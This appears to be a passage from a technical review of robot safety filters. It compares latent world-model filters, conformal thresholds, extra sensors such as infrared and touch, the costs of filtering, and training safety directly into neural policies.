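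Formal proofs can cover every state in a set instead of just a sample of them, but they are limited to simpler systems. The certificate in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers every starting state in the safe set and every action the task policy might propose, but it is for a robot whose next state is a linear function of its current state and action. For neural planners, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* reports that larger networks follow the intended path more closely but have looser provable bounds.

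### Information that the latent state loses

A latent safety filter cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one with the same latent state, however it is calibrated. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter must block as a result. They group recorded steps with similar latent states and similar actions into cells, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step.

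Suppose 100 safe steps and 10 unsafe ones fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe steps | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 1 |
| C | 25 | 9 |

To avoid accepting any unsafe step, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of B and C, because each contains at least one unsafe step. Refusing only those two cells is enough, but it also refuses 60 safe steps, so the lowest overlap such a filter can achieve is 60%.

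Mootz and colleagues tested three safety filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal. A randomly placed block was visible to the camera but did not appear in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The first filter used the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second used the latent state of a world model also trained to predict safety labels. The third had its own image encoder, trained only on those labels, while the planner kept using the ordinary world model. Each filter had a conformal threshold that should let through 2% of unsafe actions.

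| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact state, for reference | – | – | 74% | 3% | 0% |

The goal percentages cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and the collision percentages cover all 150. The trained filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because they could make different decisions within a cell. The ball hit more walls with the separate encoder than with the other two, partly because the filters for those two stopped the ball permanently in over 60% of episodes.

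The ordinary world model had kept no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one, while the separate encoder's filter did so in 86% of pairs. The ordinary filter still met its target overall, accepting 1.8% of all unsafe actions, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 2.9% for the separate encoder's filter.

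These results come from one maze and one world model. The size of the overlap depends on how finely one divides the latent space, although the separate encoder still did much better with half or twice as many latent cells. The guarantee covers one step at a time, and it applies to the random actions in the recordings, not the actions a planner would choose.

### Information that the camera never had

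A separate encoder can recover only what is in the images. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied two dangers that a colour camera misses.

In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A latent filter trained on colour images left the pan on the heat in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, the filter lifted the pan every time. A simple classifier using only colour images judged overheating correctly 87% of the time, but that figure could have been misleading because it was high mostly due to the wax usually being safe. With safe and overheated wax weighted equally, the classifier's accuracy was 63%, compared with 98% with infrared.

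Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The model had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not estimate the wax's temperature.

In the other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera images showed a spill once it happened, but not that one was about to happen. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20%. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set a conformal threshold that should let through 12% of spills, and compared the colour-only model with one that also used a touch sensor on the gripper.

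| Model | Spills allowed, full bottle | Harmless pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe, but the colour-only filter could not tell a full bottle from an empty one, so it blocked 82% of the harmless pours. A cheap sensor helped more here than any further work on the threshold would have.

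### What the robot gives up

Refused actions matter most when the robot cannot work around them. The maze filters that refused about 30% of safe actions cut the number of goals reached by roughly half. Training can recover some of this loss. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy scored lower on its task when it learned without the filter's corrections, because it had not adapted to them. It was also slightly less safe, possibly because the filter was learning from data full of the policy's unsafe proposals. Training a new policy with the finished filter in place worked about as well as training the two together.

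Computing time can rule out a design. The drone controller of Smith and colleagues took an average of 126 milliseconds per decision on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, but the drone had to act every 100 milliseconds.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, a filter also adds cost, requires more evidence for certification, and introduces more hardware and software that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. The filter needs its own checks, such as an alarm when a component stops sending its regular signal and tests for readings outside a plausible range. A learned detector adds a network, a calibration set and a threshold that someone must keep up to date.

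Which errors are acceptable in a robot depends on the alternatives to using it. A lift door must almost never close on a person, but it may reopen for no reason, since passengers can usually take the stairs. Auto GCAS, which automatically steers aircraft away from the ground, must raise very few false alarms.

### When one half is enough

Control theory may be enough on its own when engineers know the machine and control its surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can submit code over the internet to run on a group of small wheeled robots. A motion-capture system tracks the robots in an arena of about 3.7 by 4.3 metres, and a filter based on control barrier functions prevents collisions whatever the code does. The robots move simply enough for engineers to work out the safe set in advance, and nothing unfamiliar enters the arena, so an uncertainty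 estimate would add little protection and another source of false alarms. The same reasoning applies to a factory arm that always handles the same part in a fenced cell.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against a filter when a simple controller can do the task, or when engineers can test the main controller exhaustively. They also say a filter may add needless complexity when neither safety nor the mission is at stake.

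Detection alone may be enough when stopping does no harm or a person can step in. At the failure and false-alarm rates worked out earlier, a robot doing one-minute tasks for eight hours a day would call for help about seven times. If each call took two minutes, someone would spend about a quarter of an hour a day helping, which may be much less work than building and verifying a fallback policy. The alarm must still come before the damage, and stopping must be safe, which it may not be halfway through a Jenga move.

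### Training safety into the policy

Some researchers prefer a policy that seldom needs correcting. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) object that checking a controller after training provides no way to improve one that fails. Their method trains a neural controller in simulation, tests it statistically over a region of starting states, and keeps training as it enlarges the region. It produces a controller and a region in which tests support both the controller's safety and its performance. The controller runs without a filter, which avoids chatter, extra computation while the robot works, and overrides that leave the robot in states the policy never learned to handle.

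Verifying the learned policy itself works well for a robot with one fixed job. It works less well when developers keep changing the policy, because they must verify each new version. Hobbs and colleagues consider it a major advantage of safety filters that engineers can replace the main controller without verifying the filter again. They also warn that penalties for danger during training are difficult to weight and do not guarantee safety in operation. Verification of the policy also covers only a limited region, and a robot pushed outside it has no separate fallback policy unless engineers add one.
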